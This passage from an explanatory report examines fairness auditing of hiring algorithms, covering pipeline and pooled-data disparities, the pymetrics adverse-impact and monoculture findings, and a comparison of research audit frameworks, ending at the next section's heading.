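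Later stages can also compare people with whoever else got through. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that hires people fairly into teams and later promotes the best performer on each team. Suppose ten minority recruits and 20 majority recruits are equally able. The company pairs each minority recruit with a stronger majority colleague, and pairs the 20 majority recruits with one another. None of the minority recruits gets promoted, while half of the 20 majority recruits do. A manager might arrange the teams this way out of malice, or to give every minority recruit a mentor. An auditor who checked each stage separately would find nothing wrong, because the company hired fairly and promoted the best performer on every team.

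Component tests are still a good way to find things to fix, even though they are a poor basis for declaring the whole system fair. In *Practical Compositional Fairness*, Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) studied recommender systems built from several components. According to *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023), they found that making individual components fairer can make the overall system fairer.

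### When several models decide together

Some newer systems give one decision to several language models, which discuss the case before answering. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested such groups on two standard datasets. One task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other was to predict whether a bank customer would default on a loan. Each group contained three different models, which read one another's answers until they agreed or had completed five rounds. One measure of bias was the gap in accuracy between men and women. The table shows results for three groups on the income task, using two formats of discussion.

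| Accuracy gap of each model alone | Gap after discussion, format 1 | Gap after discussion, format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.136 |
| 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092 | 0.077 |
| 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.099 |

The first group was more biased than any of its members, and the second was less biased than any. Across all 20 groups, discussion usually reduced the accuracy gap slightly, by a median of 3% on the income data and 8% on the loan data. But in extreme cases, bias on one measure or another grew as much as tenfold. An increase that large can come from a starting gap close to zero. The income tests also used only 488 people, so some of the smaller shifts may be noise. The results are better evidence that a group's bias is hard to predict than that discussion makes bias worse.

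*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) is more pessimistic. It reports that bias grew over several steps even when each model showed very little on its own, because later models tended to accept and reinforce what earlier ones had written. In both cases, an auditor would have to test the combination the deployer runs.

### Averages across jobs

An auditor can test the right stage and still miss a disparity by combining decisions that should be tested separately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for each of two jobs. The system selects 60 men and 40 women for the first job, and 40 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but across both jobs the system selects 100 men and 100 women, a ratio of 1. The higher selection rate for women in the second job doesn't help a woman who wanted the first.

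*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) found a less clear-cut case of this at Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, where analysts search a vendor's platform and draw up shortlists for employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, an impact ratio of about 0.93, and the difference was not statistically significant.

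Shortlists were less even than hires. For full-time jobs, analysts shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76, while the ratio for part-time jobs was 1.03. The ratio was 1.01 for the lowest-paid jobs and 0.79 for jobs in the middle salary band. Some of the contrast arises because the reassuring figure covers hires and the others cover shortlists. Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications or experience, so the audit cannot explain the gaps. She works for Eticas, an audit firm that stands to gain if clients want broader audits, but the differences between types of job are large enough to take seriously.

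The data included nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group made up 15.6% of the city's labour force. An auditor cannot calculate an impact ratio for a group with no applicants. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the agency had failed to reach older people, whether analysts or employers had filtered them out, or whether someone had removed them when cleaning the data.

An average over several years can also hide changes in a disparity and misstate its size in individual years. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also halved, from about 18% to 9%, which would shrink a gap measured in percentage points even if nothing else changed. But if the agency had similar numbers of men and women, the ratio of their rates also moved closer to 1, from roughly 0.7 to 0.87.

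### Thresholds, and the recruiters who see the scores

A vendor can test its model at one threshold while the deployer uses another. Suppose men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve of the same width, with the women's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If 50% of men pass the vendor's threshold, 42% of women do, a ratio of 0.84. If the deployer raises the threshold until only 10% of men pass, about 7% of women do, and the ratio falls to 0.69.

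Deployers use scores differently. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that some clients of the hiring-software company pymetrics saw a simple recommendation or none, while others saw red, yellow and green labels or five tiers. A recruiter who calls only the "highly recommended" applicants has in effect chosen a stricter threshold than the one in the vendor's tests.

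Recruiters may also ignore the score. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a matter of system-level fairness, because people bring different degrees of scepticism to the same output. Suppose a tool recommends 50% of men and 42% of women, so the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.84. If recruiters call 90% of the people it recommends and 10% of the others, regardless of sex, the same ratio for calls is slightly higher, at 0.87. If they still call 90% of the people it recommends, but 15% of the other men and only 5% of the other women, the ratio drops to 0.78. An audit of the recommendations alone would give 0.84 in both cases.

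In practice, people may follow the software closely. In an experiment by Wilson and colleagues, 528 participants screened résumés alongside simulated language models that preferred applicants of certain races. According to a summary in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), participants followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the model was moderately biased. That figure is the top of a range, and an experiment lacks the pressures of a real hiring department. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a human reviewer will correct a biased score.

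Studies of real employers have found mixed results. Bommasani and colleagues cite some in which following an algorithm's recommendations led to better or less conventional hires, and one in which people who used recommendations made more discriminatory judgements than people working alone. An auditor therefore needs records of both what the software recommended and what the recruiter did. At Barcelona Activa, analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded which filters they used.

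### Feedback into later data

Decisions also affect the data that developers use next. To build a model for a client, pymetrics used at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as examples of good candidates. If earlier hiring favoured men, the model may learn to prefer traits that the men on the staff happen to share. As a rough illustration, if a model selects women at 0.84 times the men's rate and each yearly retraining multiplies that ratio by 0.84 again, the ratio will be 0.71 in the second year and 0.59 in the third. Real systems are unlikely to be so regular, and a client could weaken this effect by choosing a more balanced set of employees.

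Lending has a similar loop. As Bower and colleagues note, a credit score helps determine who gets a mortgage, but the score depends on earlier lending decisions, which used earlier scores. A lender could apply the same rule to every applicant today and still pass on the effects of past refusals.

A company that reacts to its own fairness figures can improve them without helping the people it was failing to reach. In an example from Dwork and Ilvento, a recruiter notices that its advertisements reach too few women, because sellers of household goods outbid it for new mothers. It bids more for women in general, and its figures improve. Its advertisements might now reach 50 of every 100 men and 50 of every 100 women, but none of the 30 women in each 100 who are new mothers. If new mothers keep missing out on jobs, their careers may stall, which would provide a seemingly neutral basis for later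 systems to rank them lower.

### The pymetrics study

Bommasani and colleagues observed pooling effects in real hiring decisions. Pymetrics gave them records of 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Their agreement allowed pymetrics to have confidential information removed but not to veto the findings.

Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model then gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for the position, and the researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended 58% of a position's applicants, and the researchers treated the rest as rejected. They had no records of final hiring decisions, but the average position received 2,404 applications, too many for anyone to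 read them all.

Every racial group passed the four-fifths rule when the researchers pooled all positions, as pymetrics had reported in its earlier research. But employers hire for particular jobs, and US guidelines apply the rule job by job. When the researchers tested each position separately, the results for Asian and Black applicants were much worse.

| Group | Recommended, all positions | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of group's applications sent to those positions |
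|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

A gap counted as adverse impact only if it failed the four-fifths rule and was statistically significant after a correction that limited the expected share of false alarms across hundreds of tests to 5%. Without the correction, 136 positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants, instead of 82. If Black applicants to these 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone through. For Asian applicants, the shortfall was 29,320 applications.

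These disparities arose even though the games contain no names or other obvious signs of race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. An earlier study that pymetrics commissioned had confirmed that seven of its models were built under such constraints. The disparities may have arisen because applicants for a given position differed from the people on whom pymetrics had balanced the model, but the data cannot confirm this.

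About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they therefore undercounted adverse impact, since they could not test positions with fewer than 30 applicants who had reported it. They probably did undercount the positions and people affected. It is less clear that their percentages are too low, because people who report their race may perform differently from those who don't. A drawback of testing jobs separately is that many jobs have too few applicants in a group for a useful test.

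### Rejected everywhere

The researchers used the same data to study algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. They wanted to know whether the same people were being rejected by one employer after another. Some people will be rejected everywhere by chance, so the researchers used the rejection rate for each position to calculate how many people this would happen to if the decisions were independent.

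In a simplified calculation where decisions are independent and every application has the average 41.8% chance of rejection, a person applying for four positions would have a 0.418⁴, or about 3%, chance of being rejected from all of them. The actual figure was 10%. For ten applications, the simplified baseline is about 0.02%, and the actual figure was 4%. The full calculation also showed that, for every number of applications, more people were rejected from all their positions than expected if decisions were independent. But 84% of the applicants applied only once. Just 522 applied exactly ten times, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

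Part of the explanation is that different companies sometimes used exactly the same model. This was true of 42 models, but such sharing was too rare among people's actual applications to matter much. A more general cause is that pymetrics kept an applicant's game results and reused them for up to 330 days, so different models scored the same performance.

For comparison, the researchers used a study by Kline and colleagues, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. The assumption that employers decided independently predicted the results well. Among fictitious applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no reply from either employer, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Among those with four, 28.9% got no reply from any employer, compared with a predicted 33.3%. A statistical test found no significant difference overall between the observed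 and predicted results.

The pymetrics data clearly show correlated rejections, but they don't show how much of the correlation comes from using one vendor. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the extra rejections may be a distinctive feature of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison with Kline and colleagues' study is probably weaker than it looks, because that study used fictitious applicants whose résumés were designed to be about equally appealing, which gave employers much less reason to reject the same people. Real applicants differ in ability, and if some are weaker, careful employers will often reject the same ones even if they never share an algorithm.

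The researchers also asked pymetrics to run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models, as if each person had applied for every job. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 people with usable results, so nobody was rejected by all of them. Because nobody applies for every job, the researchers then drew random sets of models for each person, using only models that had also assessed people with overlapping applications. An applicant needed 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection by every model below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation would only get the application in front of a recruiter.

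The study did not test whether the scores predict job performance, so it does not show whether the people rejected everywhere would have done those jobs well. Its data also end in 2022, and games may behave differently from software that reads résumés. More recently, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated employers who all use one language model, models from one company, or a random mixture. According to the summary in *Monocultural Biases* (2026), many applicants failed with every model even when employers used different ones. *Monocultural Biases* adds that when models share biases, some groups are rejected everywhere at higher rates than others. Buying from different vendors may therefore protect applicants less than it appears to.

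### Is it unjust for employers to share an algorithm?

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who co-wrote the pymetrics study, argues that people shut out by every employer could reasonably object to such a system if a cheap alternative existed. She suggests that employers make some screening decisions at random, so that more applicants reach a human reader at some employer. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that monoculture is less of a problem than its critics think.

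Sharing an algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. If two employers each hire one of three candidates, one candidate is left without a job however the employers choose. With one shared ranking, a given candidate misses out by coming last in two of the six possible orders, or a third of the time. With two separate rankings, the candidate misses out in 12 of the 36 possible combinations, which is also a third. The first employer's runner-up also has a good chance at the second employer, because the top candidate has already taken a job.

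This is a good answer to anyone who reads the pymetrics figures as a count of lost jobs. When a model rejects someone, the employer usually hires somebody else. But part of Creel's concern is whether a person gets human consideration at all. Hedden and Raghavan reply that getting through the first screen is worth little to someone who still doesn't get the job.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can still exclude a whole group, since a single biased algorithm would affect every employer. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, sharing one would guarantee that group's exclusion, while a mixture might not. If no algorithm were that biased, a shared algorithm could not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by accident. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and fix when it comes from a single algorithm. The pymetrics study gives this some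 support, because the researchers could examine 156 employers with data from one company.

It also matters whether the same people lose year after year. Hedden and Raghavan think that any decent algorithm will respond when someone gains experience or a qualification. The pymetrics system was less responsive, because someone who played its games badly once could be judged on that result for almost a year of applications. The repeated rejections have some justification if the games predict job performance well, but seem much harder to defend if they don't.

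Hedden and Raghavan take objections about information more seriously. Separate algorithms make different mistakes, so one employer may spot a good candidate whom another missed. In their simulations, employers with independent estimates hired better people on average than employers who shared one equally accurate estimate. A single algorithm that combined all the estimates did best, but collecting that much information may be too expensive.

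The objection Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. Suppose that 70% of people from an unfamiliar background would succeed in a job, compared with 60% of the usual recruits. If an employer tries five of them, there is about a one in six chance that no more than two will succeed. The employer may then sensibly go back to its usual recruits and never discover the mistake. If three employers each ran their own trial, the chance that all three had such a bad start would be below 1%. But if they shared one algorithm and one trial, a bad start would lead them all to the same wrong conclusion. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations, decision-makers who pooled all their information were consistently worse at identifying the better option than those who learned in separate groups.

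An algorithm can avoid this by giving extra weight to candidates about whom it has little information. Hedden and Raghavan cite a study of a Fortune 500 company's hiring data in which this approach selected a more diverse set of candidates than ranking people by estimated quality did. But each employer would bear the cost of its own experiments while the others shared the benefit, so Hedden and Raghavan doubt that a shared algorithm would explore enough in practice.

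## What do the audit frameworks written by researchers contain?

An auditor needs more than tests to find out why scores that look fair lead to unfair hiring. Someone has to decide which parts of the system to examine, which documents to request, what counts as a bad result and what happens after one. Researchers have written frameworks for this, which are step-by-step audit procedures. Some produce a list of risks, and others a pass or fail. Few come with evidence that anyone has used them on a working system.

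### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues wrote their 2020 framework for first-party auditors who examine a product while their colleagues are still building it. Eight of the nine authors worked at Google, and the ninth, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, was a fellow at Partnership on AI, whose partners include Google. The framework is therefore partly a research proposal and partly a plan by people who knew how a large company makes software. It borrows heavily from aerospace, medicine and finance, where companies have long kept records for auditors to inspect.

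In the framework by Raji and colleagues, auditors judge the product against the company's own published AI principles. Raji and colleagues accept that critics find such principles vague, but see no universal standard to use instead. They illustrate the method with an invented consultancy, Company X, whose five principles cover transparency, justice, safety, responsibility and privacy. One of its two invented clients wants a tool to screen for child abuse. The other, Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., wants its photo booths to take a picture when the customer smiles.

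The audit starts with scoping, in which the auditors work out what the product is for and whom it could hurt. They do little with the system itself at this stage. The product team supplies a requirements document and a statement of the principles that apply. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment, which covers the likely harms and their severity. Because developers may not notice their own assumptions, the reviewers should include independent experts and people from marginalised groups. The auditors expect the photo booth to do little worse than exclude or dissatisfy customers, whereas errors by the screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

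In the next stage, mapping, the auditors record who worked on what, how the development process runs and how the parts of the product fit together. This last point matters most when the product contains several models. They also read the records of earlier versions and interview the engineers, partly to learn about value judgements that don't show up in the metrics, such as whether to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases. They then begin a failure mode and effects analysis, a safety-engineering method for listing what could go wrong. For the photo booth, it reveals a problem for some autistic people and for people from cultures where smiling in a formal photograph is unusual. An accuracy test might well miss this problem, because a detector that correctly reports "no smile" counts as accurate even though the customer gets no picture.

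In the artifact collection stage, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the product team has kept the documents it should have. Two particularly useful ones are the datasheet, which describes what a dataset contains and how its makers collected it, and the model card, which describes a model's intended use and its performance for different groups. The product team should write both during development, but if they are missing, the auditors can write them or make the team do so. In the smile detector's datasheet, the training set looks reasonably balanced by gender, at 58% female and 42% male, but about 78% of the people in it are 45 or younger. The model card includes a warning that someone might misuse the detector by treating a smile as a sign of happiness.

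The auditors then run tests, starting with the failures they consider most serious. They give the smile detector images designed to confuse it, and give the screening tool varied profiles to see whether it has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They record the results in a chart that rates each risk as high, mid or low, depending on how likely and severe it is. In the example, the smile detector works worse for underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the justice principle. Both products also threaten privacy, since one handles children's records and the other handles faces.

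In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the principles and agree with the engineers on a plan to reduce the risks. They collect all the documents in a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, and condense it into a summary report. Company X can approve the photo booth if it retrains the model on more varied faces, leaves the smile trigger off unless the customer turns it on, and reassures users about how it stores their data. It may delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

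This procedure covers much more than a model-level evaluation, and it leaves a record of who decided what. But it doesn't set a limit on unequal performance. Raji and colleagues leave open how close to parity a system has to be, and suggest that the field could develop thresholds like those in safety engineering. An audit team that found an impact ratio of 0.75 would have to argue its case to the company's leadership, who could launch the product anyway. The auditors also work for the same company as the people they audit, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge the danger that an audit turns into reputation management.

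The paper reports no use of the framework on a real product. Its photo booth example has published templates but no experimental results, interview transcripts or summary report. The example helps anyone setting up an audit team see what the paperwork looks like, but it is very weak evidence that the process catches harm. The audit ends before launch, so it cannot measure the effects of later changes, such as a customer raising the threshold.

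### Three layers for language models

A large language model can write, summarise and answer questions on almost any subject, so its developer knows much less about how people will use it than a vendor of hiring software knows about the use of its product. *Auditing large language models* (2023) therefore proposes separate audits of the developer, the model and the products that other companies build on it.

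A governance audit examines how the developer manages risk, whether it has documented its design choices and training data, and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The auditors need access to staff, documents and facilities. They give their full report to the developer's management, usually in confidence, and management decides what to do about it.

A model audit takes place before anyone adapts the model for a particular product. The paper suggests testing at least how well the model performs, how it handles unexpected input, whether it leaks personal data from its training set, and how truthful it is. The auditors need deep access to the model and its training data. They should test characteristics that matter ethically, carry over to later products and can be measured with existing tools. It is hard to find characteristics that carry over. One test of truthfulness has 817 questions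 on 38 subjects, but the paper concedes that a model could do well on it and still be unreliable in a specialised field.

An application audit covers one product. The auditors check that its purpose is legal and falls within the uses the developer intended, then examine its effects on people, before launch and continuously afterwards. Black-box access is usually enough. If the effects are unacceptable, the product's owner has to redesign or withdraw it. At least a summary of the results should be public.

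Each audit produces information that the others can use. Suppose the warehouse company's software used a language model to summarise applications, and a model audit had found that the model made more mistakes with non-native English. The application auditors would check whether the vendor had accounted for this. If the logs showed that some summaries left out applicants' relevant experience, the logs would be sent to the model's developer, and at the next governance audit, the auditors would check that the developer had a process for acting on them.

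The scheme seems to prioritise the wrong audits for detecting harm and bias. The paper reasonably argues that auditors can tell little about unjust discrimination from the model alone, because such discrimination depends on the context and on local law. Application audits would therefore have to detect most of it. Yet the paper would make governance and model audits compulsory for every developer and use application audits "more selectively". It also exempts the companies that build products on these models from governance audits, on the grounds that there are too many of them to audit. Nobody would then examine how the warehouse company makes decisions, unless its product was selected for an application audit.

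Outside auditors would carry out all three audits in collaboration with the developer. The paper compares private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations as possible auditors, but does not choose among them. A private firm that the developer chooses and pays has an incentive to please its client, while a government agency might be slow. The paper proposes the framework but does not report putting any system through all three audits.

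### Hazard analysis from safety engineering

Engineers had methods for finding dangerous failures in aircraft and power stations long before anyone audited an algorithm. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) examines two of these methods as ways to find social and ethical risks in AI.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) breaks a system or process into its functions or steps. For each one, a team lists the ways it could fail, the effects, the causes and the ways of detecting the failure. The team then gives three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

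risk priority number = severity × likelihood of occurrence × difficulty of detection

Failures that are harder to detect need a higher detection score, or the failures that are easiest to catch would rank as the most dangerous. At the warehouse company, a crash of the online form might score 3 for severity, 5 for occurrence and 1 for detection, for a product of 15. A model that marks down people with gaps in their careers might score 7, 6 and 8, for a product of 336. The team would work on the model first, even if the only complaints were about the form.

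The number looks more precise than it is. A rare failure that could kill someone (10 × 2 × 4) scores 80, the same as a frequent nuisance (2 × 10 × 4), so a team that worked through the list in order of score could leave the deadly failure until later.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to avoid, such as capable women missing out on jobs. Analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. They then look for unsafe control actions, such as failing to take a necessary action, taking a wrong one, or acting at the wrong time, and work out how each could happen.

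In the warehouse example, a manager sets the threshold, the software applies it, and a monthly report might show the manager how many interviews took place. Raising the threshold to 80 without checking whom this excludes would be an unsafe control action. It could happen every month if the report did not break the interviews down by sex, because the manager would never learn of the effect. An FMEA of the components could easily miss this problem, since no component has failed. The remedy might be to add that breakdown to the report.

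In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who assess or reduce the social and ethical risks of AI at six companies. They spent about five minutes explaining each of the two methods and ten discussing it. The practitioners agreed strongly that the methods would add useful structure to their work. They liked the orderly steps of FMEA but thought it paid too little attention to the people around a system. They thought STPA did this better, though some doubted that a diagram of controls and feedback could represent society accurately.

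Both methods faced considerable practical obstacles. Product teams are rewarded for launching products, and one product manager described the methods as "so far from where our engineering culture is at". A research scientist said it was very difficult to get people to write down a model of an entire machine-learning system, which STPA requires. Several practitioners also wondered how either method would work for a language model with no defined use.

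These were first impressions from people with no expertise in safety engineering, most of whom worked for large technology companies, and none of them analysed a real system from start to finish. The study is good evidence of the obstacles to using these methods, but not of whether they find more harms than existing reviews do. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) went on to apply safety-engineering frameworks to the development of text-to-image models, which is closer to practice but still differs from auditing a deployed system.

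Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, raises a more basic objection to FMEA, arguing that it suits hardware, whose parts wear out at random and at rates engineers can measure. Software fails systematically, because of its design. A hiring model that penalises career gaps will do so every time it receives the same kind of application, so there is no failure rate to look up. Khlaaf adds that FMEA examines individual parts and so misses problems that arise from their interaction.

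This is a strong argument against taking the occurrence score literally. It seems weaker against the way Raji and colleagues use FMEA, which is mainly to decide what to test. They then use the test results to revise the ranking. A team that lists "penalises career gaps" as a possible failure has identified something to test, whatever score it assigns.

Khlaaf recommends using methods that assess the whole system and defining its operational design domain, a concept from self-driving cars. This is a written description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. For the warehouse software, it might specify shift-supervisor jobs, applications in English and a threshold between 65 and 75. A deployer who set the threshold at 80 would then know that nobody had assessed the system at that threshold.

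Auditors can't use either safety method, FMEA or STPA, to decide whether a system should exist. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender. Either method might make the software marginally safer, but neither would address the objection that this judgement shouldn't be automated at all.

### From a matrix of interests to a pass or fail

A different line of work starts with the people affected. In *The algorithm audit* (2021), Brown, Davidovic and Hasan have the auditor first describe the setting in which people use the algorithm, then list everyone it could affect and their interests. The auditor separately assesses the algorithm on 13 metrics, which cover bias, effectiveness, transparency, direct impacts, and security and access. In the paper, "algorithm" means the whole arrangement around the calculation. For instance, if a landlord's software rejects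 every tenant below a certain score, the auditor should find out who chose that cut-off and why, and test how small changes to it affect people of different incomes.

A relevancy matrix connects the metrics to the interests. Each cell records how much a bad result on one metric would threaten one interest. Brown and colleagues give part of a matrix for students whose essays a computer grades:

| Student's interest | Relevance of societal bias | Relevance of transparency about data collection and use |
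|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Low | High |
| Non-discrimination | High | Medium |

The auditor looks for metrics with low scores and high relevance. If the grading software scored poorly on societal bias, the auditor would flag a threat to non-discrimination but probably not to privacy. An audit for a regulator could stop there, while a company managing its own risks would also want to know what caused the problem and how to fix it.

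The matrix makes it harder to overlook an interest that has no convenient metric. It also requires much judgement. With 13 metrics and 20 interests, an auditor would have to fill in and justify 260 cells, and two auditors could easily disagree. Brown and colleagues call for standard scoring rules but do not supply them, and they describe the framework as a sketch that is not yet ready to implement. BABL AI's *Algorithm Auditing Framework* (2021), a blog post by the audit firm where all three authors had positions, traces the idea to an audit they faced about three years earlier. It mentions "quietly stress-testing" the framework since then but gives no results.

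The same three people and several colleagues later wrote *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which replaces the open-ended scores with a "criterion audit". The auditor breaks a law or standard into conditions that evidence can clearly show to be true or false, and the system passes only if it meets all of them.

The company under audit normally does the testing itself and submits the evidence. The auditor reviews it, asks for more if necessary, and checks that it is genuine, perhaps by watching staff repeat a calculation. A public report then states whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate showing the outcome. The paper argues that auditors are more impartial under this arrangement because they are not grading their own tests. That is plausible, but the arrangement also lets the company choose what to test and how. The paper acknowledges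 that an auditor who tests the system directly may be less likely to approve the results without scrutiny.

For New York City's hiring law, the paper sets out 14 main criteria. Eight concern the calculation of impact ratios, such as whether the company has defined what counts as a positive outcome. Three require someone in the company to be responsible for the risk of bias and to have acted on it. The other three require a proper risk assessment. The law explicitly requires only the calculation, but according to the paper, nobody can judge whether the calculation is sound without the rest.

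In one of their examples, the risk assessment notes that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor who reads this should tell the colleague checking the impact ratios, who can then ask whether the company calculated them from the candidates who reached the first page or from everyone who appeared in the list. Someone auditing only the numbers could easily miss this difference.

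The 14 criteria require the company to calculate and disclose its impact ratios, but none sets a minimum. A tool that selected women at half the rate of men could apparently pass, provided that the company had calculated the ratios properly, assessed the risk and put someone in charge of it.

The criterion audit's developers have used it commercially for the New York law and cite their published audit reports, so this framework has a record on deployed products. The paper doesn't report how many tools failed, or whether any became fairer after an audit. It gives evidence that auditors can carry out the procedure, which is more than the other frameworks here offer, but no evidence that the audits reduce discrimination.

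### An alarm that runs all the time

All of these designs rely mainly on examinations at particular moments, apart from the monitoring in application audits. Vadlamani and colleagues propose treating auditing as continuous statistical monitoring. Someone specifies a constraint, such as a minimum selection rate. As new decisions arrive, software estimates the risk that the system is violating the constraint and triggers an intervention if that risk gets too high.

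Repeating an ordinary significance test every week would produce too many false alarms. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is wrong, so the chance of at least one in 52 independent weekly tests is about 93%. Staff would soon learn to ignore the alarm. Vadlamani and colleagues point to statistical methods that account for repeated testing, but don't choose one as the standard.

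Suppose the warehouse company advances half of its male applicants, and its rule is that the rate for women must be at least 40%, which is four-fifths of the men's rate. The monitor bets that the women's rate has fallen to 30%. It starts with a total of 1 and updates it after each woman's application:

- if the system rejects her, it multiplies the total by 0.70 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.17
- if the system advances her, it multiplies the total by 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75

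The alarm goes off when the total reaches 20. If the true rate is exactly 40%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.17 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1, so the total does not grow on average. A standard theorem then guarantees that, as long as the rate stays at 40% or above, the total has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long the monitor runs.

If the rate has dropped to 30%, the total will grow. It would be about 8.7 after 100 women, of whom 30 advanced, and about 20.6 after 140 women, of whom 42 advanced. The alarm would have sounded by then. A company with 25 female applicants a week would reach 140 in under six weeks, much sooner than with a yearly audit. A company with ten a month would need more than a year.

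Smaller violations take longer to detect. A rate of 35% also breaks the rule, but this monitor would often miss it because its bets are set for a bigger drop. A monitor set to bet on 35% would need roughly 570 women on average to raise the alarm. Whoever sets the bets has to choose between detecting large violations quickly and detecting small ones reliably.

The written specification matters even more than the statistics. If the company raised its threshold in a busy month, the men's rate might fall to 25% and the women's to 22%. The impact ratio would be 0.88, which satisfies the four-fifths rule, but the alarm would eventually sound because the women's rate was below 40%. The constraint should have been a ratio, which requires a monitor that tracks both groups. The specification matters in the same way for AVOIR, a monitoring tool that one of Vadlamani's co-authors helped develop. On the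 COMPAS data, its results can support either side of the dispute, depending on which definition of fairness the user enters.

A monitor also needs timely labels, meaning the true outcomes of the cases. The warehouse company knows its selection decisions the same day, but it has to wait more than a year to learn whether a supervisor stays, so an alarm for mistaken hires would come at least a year late. The company never learns the outcome for rejected applicants. Continuous monitoring therefore works best with selection rates, if the company knows each applicant's group.

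Some of the methods Vadlamani and colleagues discuss have further conditions. In conformal prediction, a model gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency, and an auditor can check held-out cases for gaps between groups. In the version they illustrate, those cases must be exchangeable with the data used to set up the method, which roughly means that shuffling the two together would lose no information. This condition may fail when a new kind of applicant starts to apply, which is also when an alarm would be most useful.

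After an alarm, the company has to fix a system that is still making decisions, often with no time to retrain the model. Vadlamani and colleagues would count an audit as a success if its findings led to an updated model that passed. Their position paper uses old records for its COMPAS example and reports no trial on a live system, so it doesn't show how often real companies would get false alarms or what they would do about true ones.

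### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Unit audited | Evidence required | Who decides what is acceptable | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-stage internal audit | A product in development | Product documents, interviews, tests | The company, through its principles and its leadership | A plan to reduce the risk, a delay or cancellation |
| Three layers | A developer, its model and products built on it | Internal records, model tests, logs of outputs | Laws and sector standards for products; much less settled for models | The developer acts on governance findings as it sees fit; the owner redesigns or withdraws a harmful product |
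| FMEA | A system's functions or a process's steps | Experts' scores for each possible failure | The team doing the analysis | Fixes, in order of risk score |
| STPA | A system and the people who control it | A diagram of controls and feedback | The analysts, guided by what stakeholders want to protect | New design requirements, procedures or training |
| Relevancy matrix | An algorithm in its setting | Assessments of 13 metrics and their relevance to each interest | Whoever uses the audit | A warning, which the user may act on |
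| Criterion audit | A system under a particular law or standard | The company's documents, which the auditor verifies | The law or standard, as the auditors interpret it | A published fail |
| Continuous monitoring | A stream of decisions | Decisions, group membership and sometimes outcomes | Whoever writes the constraint | An alarm, then a correction |

*Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) rates existing frameworks on governance, operations and audit, and finds none advanced in all three. It lists the five-stage internal audit among the frameworks with a defined procedure. It places the risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency, in a group that is strong on principles but has no workable audit method. The paper promotes its own framework, which is a reason to find gaps in the others, but the table supports the same conclusion.

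An auditor could combine several of these designs by using STPA to identify the threshold as a danger, adding a criterion that requires the company to record every change to it, and using a monitor to track selection rates after each change. Cost would probably be the main obstacle. A vendor can budget for 14 criteria and a certificate, but a search for every way a system might hurt someone has no obvious end, which may be why only the criterion audit has paying customers.

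## What do companies do when they audit their own systems?

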